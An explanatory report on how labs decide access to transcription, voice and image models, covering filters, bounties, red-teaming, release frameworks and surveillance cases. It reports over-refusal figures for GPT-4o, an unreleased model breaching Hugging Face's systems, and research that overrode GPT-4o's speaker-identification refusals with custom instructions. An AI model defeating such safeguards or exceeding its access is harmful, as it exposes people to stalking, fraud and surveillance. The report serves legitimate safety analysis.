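# Release Decisions for Transcription, Speech and Image Models, and the Use of Misuse Bounties to Test Them

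## The models, how they are misused and how they are tested

Transcription models turn recorded speech into text, speech synthesisers turn text into speech, and image generators make pictures from written descriptions. All three are dual-use, meaning their ordinary abilities serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The companies that build them therefore have to decide who may use them and in what form. Some of these companies also ask outsiders to look for ways to misuse the models, and a few pay for the findings.

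### What goes in and what comes out

A transcription model turns recorded speech into text. Many products also mark where one speaker stops and another starts. Speaker identification goes further and works out who is talking by comparing the voice with earlier recordings of known people.

A speech synthesiser turns text into audio, using a stock voice or, with some models, a particular person's voice copied from a recording, which is called voice cloning. The *vLLM-Omni Technical Report* (2026), which describes software for running many kinds of model, lists a synthesiser called Ming-omni-tts that takes text and an optional reference recording, which allows voice cloning.

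Image generators produce a picture from a written prompt. Editing models also accept a picture, so a user can upload a photograph and describe the change. This design raises more concern about misuse because the photograph may show a real person.

Voice assistants used to rely on separate models to transcribe the question, compose an answer and read it aloud. *OmniVChat* (2026), a paper on spoken and visual dialogue, contrasts that arrangement with OpenAI's GPT-4o of 2024, which processed sound directly and answered in 320 milliseconds on average. A single multimodal model, one that handles several kinds of data, can now do all three jobs. *AR-Omni* (2026) describes one that can transcribe a recording, convert text to speech or create an image from a caption when given a plain instruction. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes another that accepts and produces text, sound and images. A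 developer that releases such a model releases transcription, speech and image generation together, unless it switches some of them off.

More than 150 million people use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features each week, according to an OpenAI count reported in *One model talks, another one thinks*. People also make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

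### The same ability in the wrong hands

A firm that transcribes its customer calls can search them for recurring complaints. Transcription also removes an old limit on eavesdropping, since someone used to have to spend about an hour listening to each hour of intercepted conversation. A model converts that hour into searchable text for very little money, so a government that records a whole city's calls can search all of them for one name and use speaker identification to match voices to people. No single request reveals its purpose, because the firm and the secret police both upload a recording and ask for a transcript.

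Voice cloning can let someone who has lost their speech to motor neurone disease type a sentence and have a synthesiser say it in their former voice, provided that old recordings survive. A fraudster can use the same inputs, a recording and a text, to phone a parent and pretend to be their child in urgent need of money.

Losses from voice-cloning fraud are hard to estimate because the FBI and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, don't report them separately. *AI is giving hackers an edge* (Bacon, 2026) reports that the FBI put American losses from all AI-related crime in 2025 at more than $893 million. *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) reports that the FBI has received over 22,000 complaints that mention AI. The FTC (2026) counted $3.5 billion in reported losses to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 level, but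 that total includes scams that didn't use AI.

Image models have a legitimate use in ordinary photo editing, such as changing a background or removing a stranger from a holiday picture. A good editing model changes what the user asks for and keeps the rest, above all the face. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports an improvement here, with edits now retaining more of the original's details. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests and safeguards at release.) The card also warns that, without safeguards, the model's greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes (realistic fabricated images or recordings of real people), including sexual ones. A sexual deepfake can humiliate its victim even when every viewer knows it is fake, so labelling it as AI-made solves only part of the problem.

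### Weights, hosted services and safeguards

A trained model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement. Some developers publish the weights for download, as the developer of HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni did under a licence that permits commercial use on certain conditions. Others keep the weights on their own computers and offer a hosted service, where users send requests over the internet and receive only the results. These are two of several access levels, which range from withholding a model altogether to letting anyone download it.

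After release, a developer that hosts its model as a service can still repair a fault for every user at once, read its logs and close accounts, but one that publishes the weights can do none of this. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of open models face attackers with full access to the model's internals, and cannot mitigate a vulnerability once the model is released.

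A safeguard is anything that stops or limits misuse. Trained refusal is a safeguard built into the model's weights during training, when the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests. A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks the model's inputs or outputs. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a typical filter, which takes in text or an image and returns a yes-or-no flag, along with a score for each category of harm.

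An input filter checks the request before the main model runs, and an output filter checks the result before the user gets it. ChatGPT Images 2.5 has both. A language model first checks the prompt against OpenAI's policies. A second model then checks the text and any uploaded picture, and afterwards the finished image. Live speech leaves less time for checks, because the user hears the beginning of an answer before the rest has been generated. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) explains that the company's voice system checks both the user's speech and the model's during the conversation, and can interrupt an answer, play a spoken safety message or end the call. A filter that checks only the transcript may catch a threat or a scam script, but it can't tell a cloned voice from the real one, because the transcripts look the same.

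Filters make two kinds of errors. They can stop something harmless (a false alarm) or let something harmful through (a miss). Most filters produce a score, so the operator has to choose the score at which blocking starts. A stricter setting reduces misses but causes more false alarms. At 4 billion images a week, a filter that wrongly stopped one image in a thousand would frustrate users about 4 million times a week.

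OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with prompts it had designed to produce forbidden images. For the Sunburst version of the model, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% ended in an unsafe image that a user would have seen. The safeguards therefore missed nearly one in twenty of the prompts that did not lead to a harmless image. For sexual content, only 10.4% of prompts led to a harmless image, and the safeguards blocked 89.1% and missed 0.52%, or about one in 170 of the prompts that did not lead to a harmless image. OpenAI cautions that these deliberately difficult prompts do not reflect ordinary traffic. The test also could not measure false alarms, because every prompt was meant to produce a forbidden image.

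A filter for child sexual abuse material that OpenAI released in November 2026 shows how one kind of error, false alarms, can fall steeply while the other, misses, hardly changes. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the company's estimate that the new filter would flag 48% fewer images than the old one while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones.

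An overall rate can also hide large differences between groups. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) pointed to OpenAI's own breakdown by race. The filter caught about 61.3% of the abuse images labelled "Black" and 84.5% to 90.3% of those for the other groups, which means it missed nearly 39% compared with 10% to 16%. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is much more likely to go undetected. Rodriguez and colleagues still credit OpenAI for publishing the numbers, because the makers of competing filters publish no comparable figures.

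### Experts, bounties and challenges

A developer's own test set contains only attacks the developer thought of. To find others, companies borrowed a practice from computer security, where a "red team" plays the attacker so the defenders can learn from it. People now use the term for several quite different arrangements.

| | Expert red-teaming | Misuse bounty | Red-team challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
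| Who takes part | Specialists whom the developer selects and engages | Anyone whom the programme accepts | Anyone who enters, often hundreds of people |
| When | Usually before release | Usually after release, for months or with no end date | During a fixed contest of days or weeks |
| What earns payment | The specialists' time, whatever they find | A finding that meets the programme's conditions | Success at the set tasks, for a share of a prize pool |
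| Who sees the results | The developer; the public may get a summary in the system card | The developer; the finder may have to stay silent | The organisers, and often the public through a paper |

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes expert red-teaming as work with domain experts to evaluate a model's capabilities and risks. OpenAI used it on GPT-Live, a voice model, before launching it in July 2026. Internal and external testers attacked the model in several languages, first with no safety training and then in two more rounds as the safeguards improved. They tested for risks including impersonation, speaker identification and scams. They also worked without the surrounding filters, so they could see what the model's own training achieved, which outsiders attacking a finished product can rarely do.

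A misuse bounty adapts the bug bounty, in which software companies have long paid outsiders to report security holes. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public programme for safety problems that do not count as security holes, such as attacks that hijack an AI agent acting for a user. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI runs private programmes for jailbreaks that involve particular dangers, and it made one of these permanent in July (OpenAI, 2026). Selected applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement and can earn $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a whole set of forbidden requests about biology. A bounty's conditions and the proof it accepts strongly affect what it can find.

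In a red-team challenge, many people attack models under common rules. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest for which 504 people registered and in which 217 solved at least one of the 11 tasks. Nearly all of those 217 solved the easiest task, and about a third solved the hardest. Because the organisers logged everyone's progress, they learned how difficult each defence was to break as well as whether anyone could break it. Bozdemir and colleagues regard contests, bounties and red-teaming as complementary because bounties find failures in products people are using, while contests show how attacking skill is spread across a crowd.

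Suppose a hosted service clones a voice only after the voice's owner has recorded a statement of consent, but its check sometimes accepts a statement from someone else.

A telephone fraud specialist hired by the developer two months before launch might find this flaw in her first week, but if she is assigned to test for something else, the model will launch with it. Her fee is the same whether or not she finds it. Her report goes to the developer, who can repair the check, postpone the launch or accept the risk. The public will probably read at most one sentence about it. The GPT-Live card is similarly brief, reporting that voice cloning and impersonation complied with policy by default but not how many attempts were made.

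Under a bounty, an outsider would find the flaw in the running service, perhaps after criminals had found it. Payment would depend on the programme's scope, meaning the models, products and kinds of finding it covers. OpenAI's biology programme would not pay for this flaw. Its public programme might, because it considers other flaws case by case if they open a direct path to user harm and have a discrete fix, and a faulty consent check could plausibly qualify. Because payment is uncertain, an outsider has little reason to spend a month looking for such a flaw.

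A challenge would catch the flaw only if the organisers had thought of it in advance, at least roughly. They could hire an actor, treat the actor as not having consented for the purposes of the challenge, and invite entrants to make the service speak in that voice. If 40 of 300 entrants succeeded, the developer would know that the flaw is easy to find, which a single bounty report could not show. Competitors and customers would learn this too if the results were published in a paper.

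In each case, the developer of a hosted service can fix the check and protect every user the same day. If it had published the weights instead, anyone running a downloaded copy could leave out the consent step, and even an excellent report would help only with the next model.

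## How a lab decides who may use a model

A developer has to choose an access level before it designs filters, consent checks or bounties, because the access level determines which of them can work. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, set out the best-known framework for this choice in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The paper replaces the labels "open" and "closed" with six levels, from systems that nobody outside the developer can use to systems whose developers publish everything, including the training data. For voice and image models, five levels cover most practical decisions.

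### Five access levels

**Withheld.** The developer keeps the model to itself and can still choose any other level later. Its main safeguard is the security of its own computers. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out in August that Astra, a general-purpose model then in development, could break into well-defended systems, so it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It has since released the model. A withheld model can still do harm. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) recounts how a different unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face's systems.

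With **preset outputs only**, the developer runs the model and offers users a fixed set of options. A speech company might accept any text but read it only in stock voices, as OpenAI did with its Voice Engine model while reserving voice cloning for a few partners. A fraudster could use such a service to read a scam script, but not in the voice of the victim's daughter. The developer can remove a voice, but it can't recall recordings that customers have already made. This level hardly suits transcription, because customers want their own recordings transcribed. For image models, it usually means a gallery of samples. Solaiman notes that developers can choose these selectively, for example by showing only animals or human silhouettes, which reveals little about what the model could do with a real face.

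**Vetted customers.** The developer checks who its customers are and what they want the model for before giving them access. If it hosts the model, it can log their use and revoke their access. Solaiman points out that an approved customer can still share a password or a screen with someone who wasn't approved. Vetting is much weaker when customers receive the weights, because one leak defeats it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's 2023 release of its language model LLaMA as evidence that restrictions on who may download weights are hard to enforce.

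**Public service.** Anyone who accepts the terms can use the model, but only on the developer's computers. The developer can use filters, logs, account bans and rate limits (caps on how much one user can generate). It can also add a provenance mark, such as metadata or a hidden watermark, to show that AI made the picture or recording. If things go badly, it can close the service. Meta took down the public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for science, within three days. Closing a service stops new outputs but doesn't remove existing ones, such as a deepfake already circulating in a school's group chats. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples). Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Release* that fine-tuning can override a model's safety training even when the customer means no harm.

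Once a developer releases a model's weights for download, filters, logs and bans stop working for anyone who runs a private copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that safety training is the only safeguard that still applies, and that an attacker can undo it with a small number of harmful examples. Users can also remove provenance marks. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes the weights of its models. The developer can't reverse the release. Microsoft removed the code for its VibeVoice speech model in 2025, but copies remained in circulation.

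Tse and colleagues identify keeping hazardous material out of the training data as a more durable defence, because nobody can reactivate an ability the model never learned. This works best when the dangerous knowledge is distinct from the useful knowledge, as with certain facts about pathogens. It does little to prevent voice cloning, because a model learns to copy voices from ordinary speech and there is nothing hazardous to remove.

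### From release to access

Solaiman's 2023 levels describe what a developer makes available. In 2025, she and her colleagues argued that availability only partly determines who can use a model, because people also need the means to use what they can download. They split access into three parts: resourcing (the hardware and money a model needs), technical usability (the skill needed to use it and the tools that make it easier to use) and utility (what the model offers, such as the languages it supports or the ability to handle images).

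By their figures, running Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model with public weights, required at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000 upfront. Few fraudsters would spend that. Image generators are much smaller, and Kapoor and colleagues observed in 2024 that many prominent ones could run on an iPhone or a MacBook. Hardware costs therefore offer some protection against misuse of the largest text models but almost none against misuse of image models.

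A model can become easier to use after release without any action by the developer. An app can put a simple interface on an image generator, so that a teenager who could never have installed the model can use it. Solaiman and colleagues describe deepfake apps of this kind that people have used to make sexual images, with minors among both the makers and the victims.

### The decision in four steps

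The lab first establishes what the model can do without safeguards. For a hosted model, testers can use a version that rarely refuses. If the lab intends to publish the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model as an attacker would. Tse and colleagues recommend judging it by the most that a skilled and well-funded attacker could get out of it. The test has to suit the harm. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says the company extended its safety measurements to audio by transcribing the sound and running the text through its existing tests. This would catch spoken threats, but it would not measure how well a model clones a voice, because the transcript records only the words.

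Next comes marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models:

1. Name the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Gather evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Ask how easily new defences could meet it.
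6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

One paper checked seven earlier studies of misuse, including one on voice-cloning scams, and found that six had left the analysis incomplete. It then worked through two cases. It found that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. Open models added more risk in the case of sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such fakes possible, but people could now fine-tune an open model on a particular person and pass it to others who had no skill.

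The finding on software flaws is out of date. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra, given the right tools, can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even in many well-defended systems and without step-by-step human direction. Assessments of marginal risk need repeating as models and defences improve. The finding on sexual images has held up better, because nobody can withdraw the models that caused the concern.

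The lab then asks whether its safeguards would hold at the proposed access level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for its most dangerous capabilities, lists three claims a developer might make: malicious users can't get the model to help, monitoring will catch them before they do too much harm, or the people with access won't misuse it. A lab with vetted customers on a hosted service can make all three. A public service has to rely on the first two. A lab that publishes weights can claim only that the model won't help malicious users, and fine-tuning can make that claim false.

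Finally, the lab considers what it could reverse if its estimates were wrong. One option is to widen access in stages. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and studied possible harms between stages. Z.AI had vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staging depends on keeping the weights secure in the meantime. Stability AI first released its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted version, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

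### A worked example

A simple formula combines several of these considerations:

expected harm = users × share attempting misuse × share succeeding × harm per success

Suppose a lab has built a voice-cloning model and is choosing between a public service and downloadable weights. Every number below is invented.

| | Public service | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Users in a year | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
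| Share attempting fraud | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Share of those who succeed | 10% | 80% |
| Successful frauds | 100 | 800 |
| Harm per success | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected harm in a year | $500,000 | $4,000,000 |

The weights have fewer users because running them takes some effort. In this example, 1,000 people attempt fraud either way, so the eightfold difference in harm comes entirely from the share who succeed. The public service stops most of these attempts with a consent check and account bans. With the weights, one capable person can remove the consent check and share the altered copy for everyone else to use. Tse and colleagues describe this route from skilled developers to ordinary users.

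Counting only the marginal risk reduces both totals. If 70% of the successful fraudsters would have done just as well with an existing tool, the release adds $150,000 of harm if the model is offered as a public service and $1.2 million if its weights are released. The ratio stays the same.

The gap grows over time. Suppose the lab studies the first year's frauds and improves its checks so that only 2% of attempts on the public service succeed after that. Over five years, the service would cause $900,000 of harm before any deduction for existing tools, while the weights, which the lab cannot fix, would cause $20 million.

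Different guesses could narrow the gap. If the weights were so hard to run that only 200 fraudsters used them, the yearly harm would be $800,000, not much more than the public service causes. The harm would stay that low only until someone built an app that made the weights easy to use.

The formula's main weakness is that nobody knows what share of users will attempt misuse, and a lab that publishes weights has no logs to estimate it from. Money is also a poor measure of the harm a sexual deepfake does to its victim. The formula leaves out benefits too, such as letting a hospital run the weights on its own computers without sending patients' recordings to another company. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own method, which assesses added risk but offers no way to weigh it against added benefit.

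### What OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers

OpenAI's formal process for dangerous capabilities tracks three categories: biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Each category has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders then decide, and a board committee oversees them.

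OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Net new" means the harm was impossible on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021.

Voice fraud falls far short of that bar. Even the $3.5 billion that Americans reported losing to imposter scams of every kind in 2025 is a small fraction of it. Sexual deepfakes arguably meet the last criterion, since a victim can't get a circulating picture back, but they do not kill thousands. They are also not clearly new. Kapoor and colleagues mention a Telegram bot that had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020.

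OpenAI therefore handles impersonation and sexual deepfakes through its usage policies, the rules on what customers may not do, and the safeguards that enforce them. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI relied on filters to stop deepfakes, while its Preparedness assessment dealt with the tracked categories and included a test in which the model drew its answers to biology questions. The review of GPT-Live was divided the same way. Red-teamers tested impersonation and speaker identification, but the decision by OpenAI's advisory group concerned only the three tracked categories.

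This division matters most when safeguards fall short. If a model reaches the High threshold in biology, the framework forbids release until OpenAI has reduced the risk sufficiently. The framework has no comparable threshold for a model that can imitate anyone's voice from a few seconds of audio. OpenAI may still decide to hold that model back, but outsiders have no published standard to check the decision against. The company's permanent jailbreak bounty follows the same priorities, since it covers biology.

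The boundaries can change. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories because it did not meet the criteria, and in August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework as its models approached the Critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with Californian and European law, sets a lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. But those losses must come from a single incident, so thousands of separate scam calls would still not count. The document also adds "harmful manipulation", meaning influence operations and election interference, but OpenAI calls its approach to this category exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

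Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) goes somewhat further by making harmful manipulation one of its main misuse categories, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The category concerns manipulation that could cause large-scale harm. Google DeepMind (2026), the company's AI laboratory, describes its threshold for this category as exploratory and tests for it by measuring how far conversations with a model change people's attitudes and behaviour. A cloned voice deceives people about who is speaking, so a mother can send money to a caller who sounds like her son without changing her opinions. Google leaves risks outside the framework to its general safety practices, so it treats ordinary voice fraud and sexual deepfakes much as OpenAI does.

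### When rivals release an equivalent

Critics argue that withholding a model achieves little once another company has released one just as good, because fraudsters will use that model instead and the lab will only have deprived its honest customers.

Both companies partly accept this in their frameworks. Google considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models when judging whether a release is acceptable. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

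The argument is strong for basic sexual image generation, because capable models already run on home computers and no lab can recall them. It is weaker when the new model is better or easier to use. A free app with millions of users differs from a rival's weights that take an afternoon to install, even if both produce identical pictures. If labs use the argument repeatedly, each release also becomes the baseline for justifying the next one. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even when every release looks acceptable by itself, and they recommend that developers periodically review the whole trend.

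### Who gets to choose

Another objection is that vetting gives a lab power over which researchers, businesses and countries get a useful tool. Solaiman warned in 2023 that such decisions concentrate influence in a few rich companies, mostly in the West. Vetting can also exclude people whose usefulness nobody foresaw. For example, a small charity that wants to restore lost voices may look less impressive on an application than a large broadcaster. A more cynical objection is that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to advertise its power.

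Publishing a model's weights spreads power only among people who run models. A woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake has no say in the rules, whether the lab or a downloader sets them. With a hosted service, she can at least complain to the provider, which can close the user's account.

A lab can address the concern about power better by changing how it vets users than by abandoning vetting. It can publish its criteria, admit independent researchers (including critics) and widen access as its safeguards improve.

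The charge of marketing is harder to settle, because a warning can be both sincere and good publicity. A large sacrifice by the lab is some evidence that the warning is more than advertising. According to Axios, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks around the time of its warning about Astra, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. A lab that keeps a voice model for selected customers may give up very little by comparison, especially if those customers pay well.

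## Releasing transcription models

Developers usually release transcription models more freely than models that generate speech or images. Transcription models don't produce voices or images that could be used to impersonate someone. Filtering requests would also catch little misuse, since a request to transcribe a recording doesn't reveal its purpose. Many users also have good reason to keep their recordings on their own computers.

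Microsoft has treated speech and transcription models differently within its VibeVoice family. It withdrew the VibeVoice speech code over misuse, and four months later published a transcription model, VibeVoice-ASR, for anyone to download, according to the project's public page, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025).

### Whisper and its successors

OpenAI set the precedent with Whisper, which it released under the MIT licence on 21 September 2022, according to *Whisper (speech recognition system)*. The licence lets anyone use, alter or sell the software. OpenAI trained the model on 680,000 hours of labelled audio, and its *Whisper* page reports that the model works on many kinds of recording without further training.

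OpenAI's *Model Card* for Whisper cautioned against transcribing people recorded without their consent and against using the model to classify speakers or infer their attributes. It also warned that cheap transcription could help more people build surveillance systems, and that the model might recognise some individuals. But OpenAI expected that the cost of transcription was not what limited surveillance.

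That expectation is only partly convincing. Suppose an agency intercepts a million three-minute calls a day. Listening to all 50,000 hours of speech would take 6,250 people working eight hours each. Few agencies could pay for that, so cheap transcription makes a large difference. By 2022, however, a rich government could already buy automatic transcription. Whisper probably mattered more to poorer agencies, private investigators and jealous partners, because it gave them a good tool for free.

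OpenAI can't enforce the cautions in the model card, because the licence doesn't include them and OpenAI can't see what people do with their copies. Others can also add abilities that OpenAI left out. For example, OpenAI had not thoroughly tested whether Whisper could tell speakers apart, but Collabora's *Introducing Aavaaz* advertises a free package that runs Whisper on a customer's own servers and adds speaker names. The package can also remove personal information from transcripts, which a careful clinic could do, but a careless employer could use the package and leave that information in.

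Newer models have speaker labels built in. VibeVoice-ASR takes up to an hour of audio at once and produces a transcript showing who spoke, when, and what they said. Older systems cut long recordings into short pieces and could lose track of which voice was which. The *VIBEVOICE-ASR Technical Report* (2026) explains that a language model writes the speaker labels, times and words in a single sequence. Users can also supply names or technical terms for the model to listen for, which helps a doctor who dictates drug names and would equally help a police force with a list of suspects. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* download page has shown about 701,000 downloads of the model, though one person can download it many times.

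A version for live speech followed in September 2026. The *VibeVoice-ASR-Streaming Technical Report* (2026) compares it with Microsoft's hosted service, Azure ConversationTranscriber, using an error rate that also counts words credited to the wrong speaker. On a multilingual set of conversations, the downloadable model had an error rate of 22.75%, compared with 27.06% for the hosted service. The downloadable model still makes many mistakes, especially when people talk over each other for long periods. But a customer who lost access to the hosted service could replace it with something better at no charge.

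The live model covers ten languages, while *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, which Mistral announced on 1 December 2026, handles more than 50 and separates speakers.

### Four abilities

People often use "speech recognition" loosely for several abilities that carry different risks.

| Ability | Example of the output | How developers treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing down words | "I'll be there at six." | Widely available for download |
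| Telling speakers apart | "Speaker 2: I'll be there at six." | Widely available for download |
| Identifying a speaker | "This is Dana Reed's voice." | OpenAI trains its voice assistants to refuse |
| Inferring traits | "The speaker sounds Scottish and angry." | OpenAI has its assistants refuse some questions and answer others cautiously |

A label such as "Speaker 2" applies only within one recording. To follow the same person from Monday's call to Tuesday's, someone has to compare the voices with a separate tool or find a name in the conversation. Finding a name is often easy. If Speaker 2 says "Dana here" once in an hour-long call, everything under that label can be attributed to Dana.

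OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) sets out rules for the two riskier abilities. GPT-4o should refuse to name someone from the sound of their voice. It may name a speaker whom the recording identifies, and it may recognise a famous quotation. If it is asked who is speaking when a stranger reads "four score and seven years ago", it should answer Abraham Lincoln.

The rules for questions about a speaker's traits depend on whether a voice could plausibly reveal the answer. OpenAI trained the model to refuse questions about intelligence, religion, race or criminal history, which it considers impossible to determine from audio alone. The model may give hedged answers about accent and nationality, which a listener might reasonably guess, though OpenAI acknowledges that such answers could assist surveillance.

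### How well the restrictions work

OpenAI compared an early version of GPT-4o with the one it released in 2024:

| Test | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a speaker when it should | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Identifies a speaker when it should | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Handles trait questions correctly | 0.60 | 0.84 |

Wrongful identifications fell from 17 in 100 to 2. The released model still refused 17 of every 100 requests that it should have answered, including some about famous speeches. The trait score is harder to interpret because it combines two kinds of question. A model loses marks both for wrongly guessing a speaker's religion and for wrongly refusing to describe an accent, though only the first is objectionable.

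The training worked less well when outsiders tried to get round it. *The Model Hears You* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on recordings of 12 public figures, all published after the model's training data ended. The researchers discarded any clip in which the model could name the speaker from the words alone. They also wrote instructions to overcome its refusals. With these instructions, GPT-4o refused to name the speaker in between 1.5% and 16.1% of the remaining clips, depending on the speaker. When it answered, it was right every time about Donald Trump and 11.5% of the time about the poet Ocean Vuong. For half of the 12, at least 49% of its answers were correct.

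OpenAI's score of 0.98 and these low refusal rates can both be accurate, because OpenAI chose the requests in its own test, while the low rates come from tests in which skilled people tried to defeat the safeguard. The low rates matter more for judging the risk from a determined stalker.

The experiment provides less evidence about private individuals. He and colleagues suggest that the ability extends beyond celebrities, but they tested only people whose voices are widely available online. A model can hardly name a bus driver if its training data doesn't link the driver's voice to a name. The restriction mainly protects people from casual curiosity, since an agency that already has labelled recordings of the driver could use dedicated voice-matching software instead of a chatbot.

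He and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o would judge emotions in a simulated workplace after telling it not to. It refused for only 43.1% of 174 audio clips, but it refused every time when they gave it a written transcript instead. They therefore recommend giving a language model the sound of a voice only when the task needs it. A company could transcribe its calls first and pass on just the text, which contains no accent or tone. This would help a company that wants to avoid such judgements, perhaps because the EU bans AI that infers emotions at work, but it wouldn't stop a company that wants to make them.

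Laws on collecting voiceprints can apply even to people who run their own copies of a model, though they can be enforced only if someone discovers the violation. Illinois, for example, requires private entities to give written notice and get written consent before collecting a voiceprint, whatever software they use.

Newer models are harder to compare with GPT-4o. Testers who attacked GPT-Live covered both speaker identification and sensitive traits, but OpenAI gives no success rate for either in its account of their work. It says only that later rounds of testing confirmed its fixes were robust. Its written discussion of scores covers topics such as sexual content and users' emotional reliance on the model. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the 2024 figures have improved.

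### A documented case of mass surveillance

The Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud shows what a supplier can do when a customer uses hosted services for surveillance. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, February 2025) reported an Associated Press investigation. An Israeli intelligence officer told the reporters that the military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to compile material from mass surveillance, including phone calls and audio messages, which it transcribed and translated. He used the system to search the resulting text for terms and patterns. Internal Microsoft data confirmed heavy use of transcription and translation tools after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The data also showed use of OpenAI models but did not specify which, so there is no evidence that Whisper was among them.

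In August 2025 the Guardian reported on an archive of Palestinian phone calls that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, kept on Azure. The newspaper drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources, according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The system had been running since 2022, and three sources from the unit said it had helped prepare deadly airstrikes. Davies and Abraham (2025) report in *Israel/OPT* that the unit collected millions of calls a day.

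Microsoft's standard terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft (2025) opened a formal review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. On 25 September, Smith (2025), the company's president, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith did not mention transcription, so the evidence for its use comes from the Associated Press.

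During the review, Microsoft did not look at the ministry's data, because it promises customers that it won't. It relied on its own financial statements, contracts and messages, and Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources with information that Microsoft could not access. The same promise that stops Microsoft from looking at a hospital's recordings also stopped it from looking at the ministry's archive. The supplier of a hosted service can cut off a customer, but it first has to learn what the customer is doing, which in this case took about three years and a newspaper's reporting.

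Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports that Covington's findings did not change after September. It also notes press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. Microsoft still supplies the ministry with other services, including language translation. The company says it is strengthening the checks it makes before signing national security contracts, and that it has given employees an anonymous way to report concerns about how customers use its technology.

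The withdrawal hindered the customer, because storing and processing so many calls takes a great deal of computing. But it could not remove the ability to transcribe them, because anyone with enough computers can run a downloaded model. A ban on speaker identification would not have helped much either. Mednick and colleagues explain that the intercepted calls in a person's profile already came with the names and numbers of the people on the line.

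### Invented text

Transcription models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they write sentences that nobody spoke. A model such as Whisper produces text piece by piece, predicting what is likely to come next from the audio and the text so far. When the audio is silent or unclear, it may continue with something plausible instead of stopping. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper hallucinates, and Mednick and colleagues report that the additions can include racial commentary and violent rhetoric.

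*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found whole invented phrases or sentences in roughly 1% of the transcripts it examined. About 38% of the inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence to an innocent remark. At that 1% rate, a service that handles a million recordings a day would produce about 10,000 transcripts with invented text daily.

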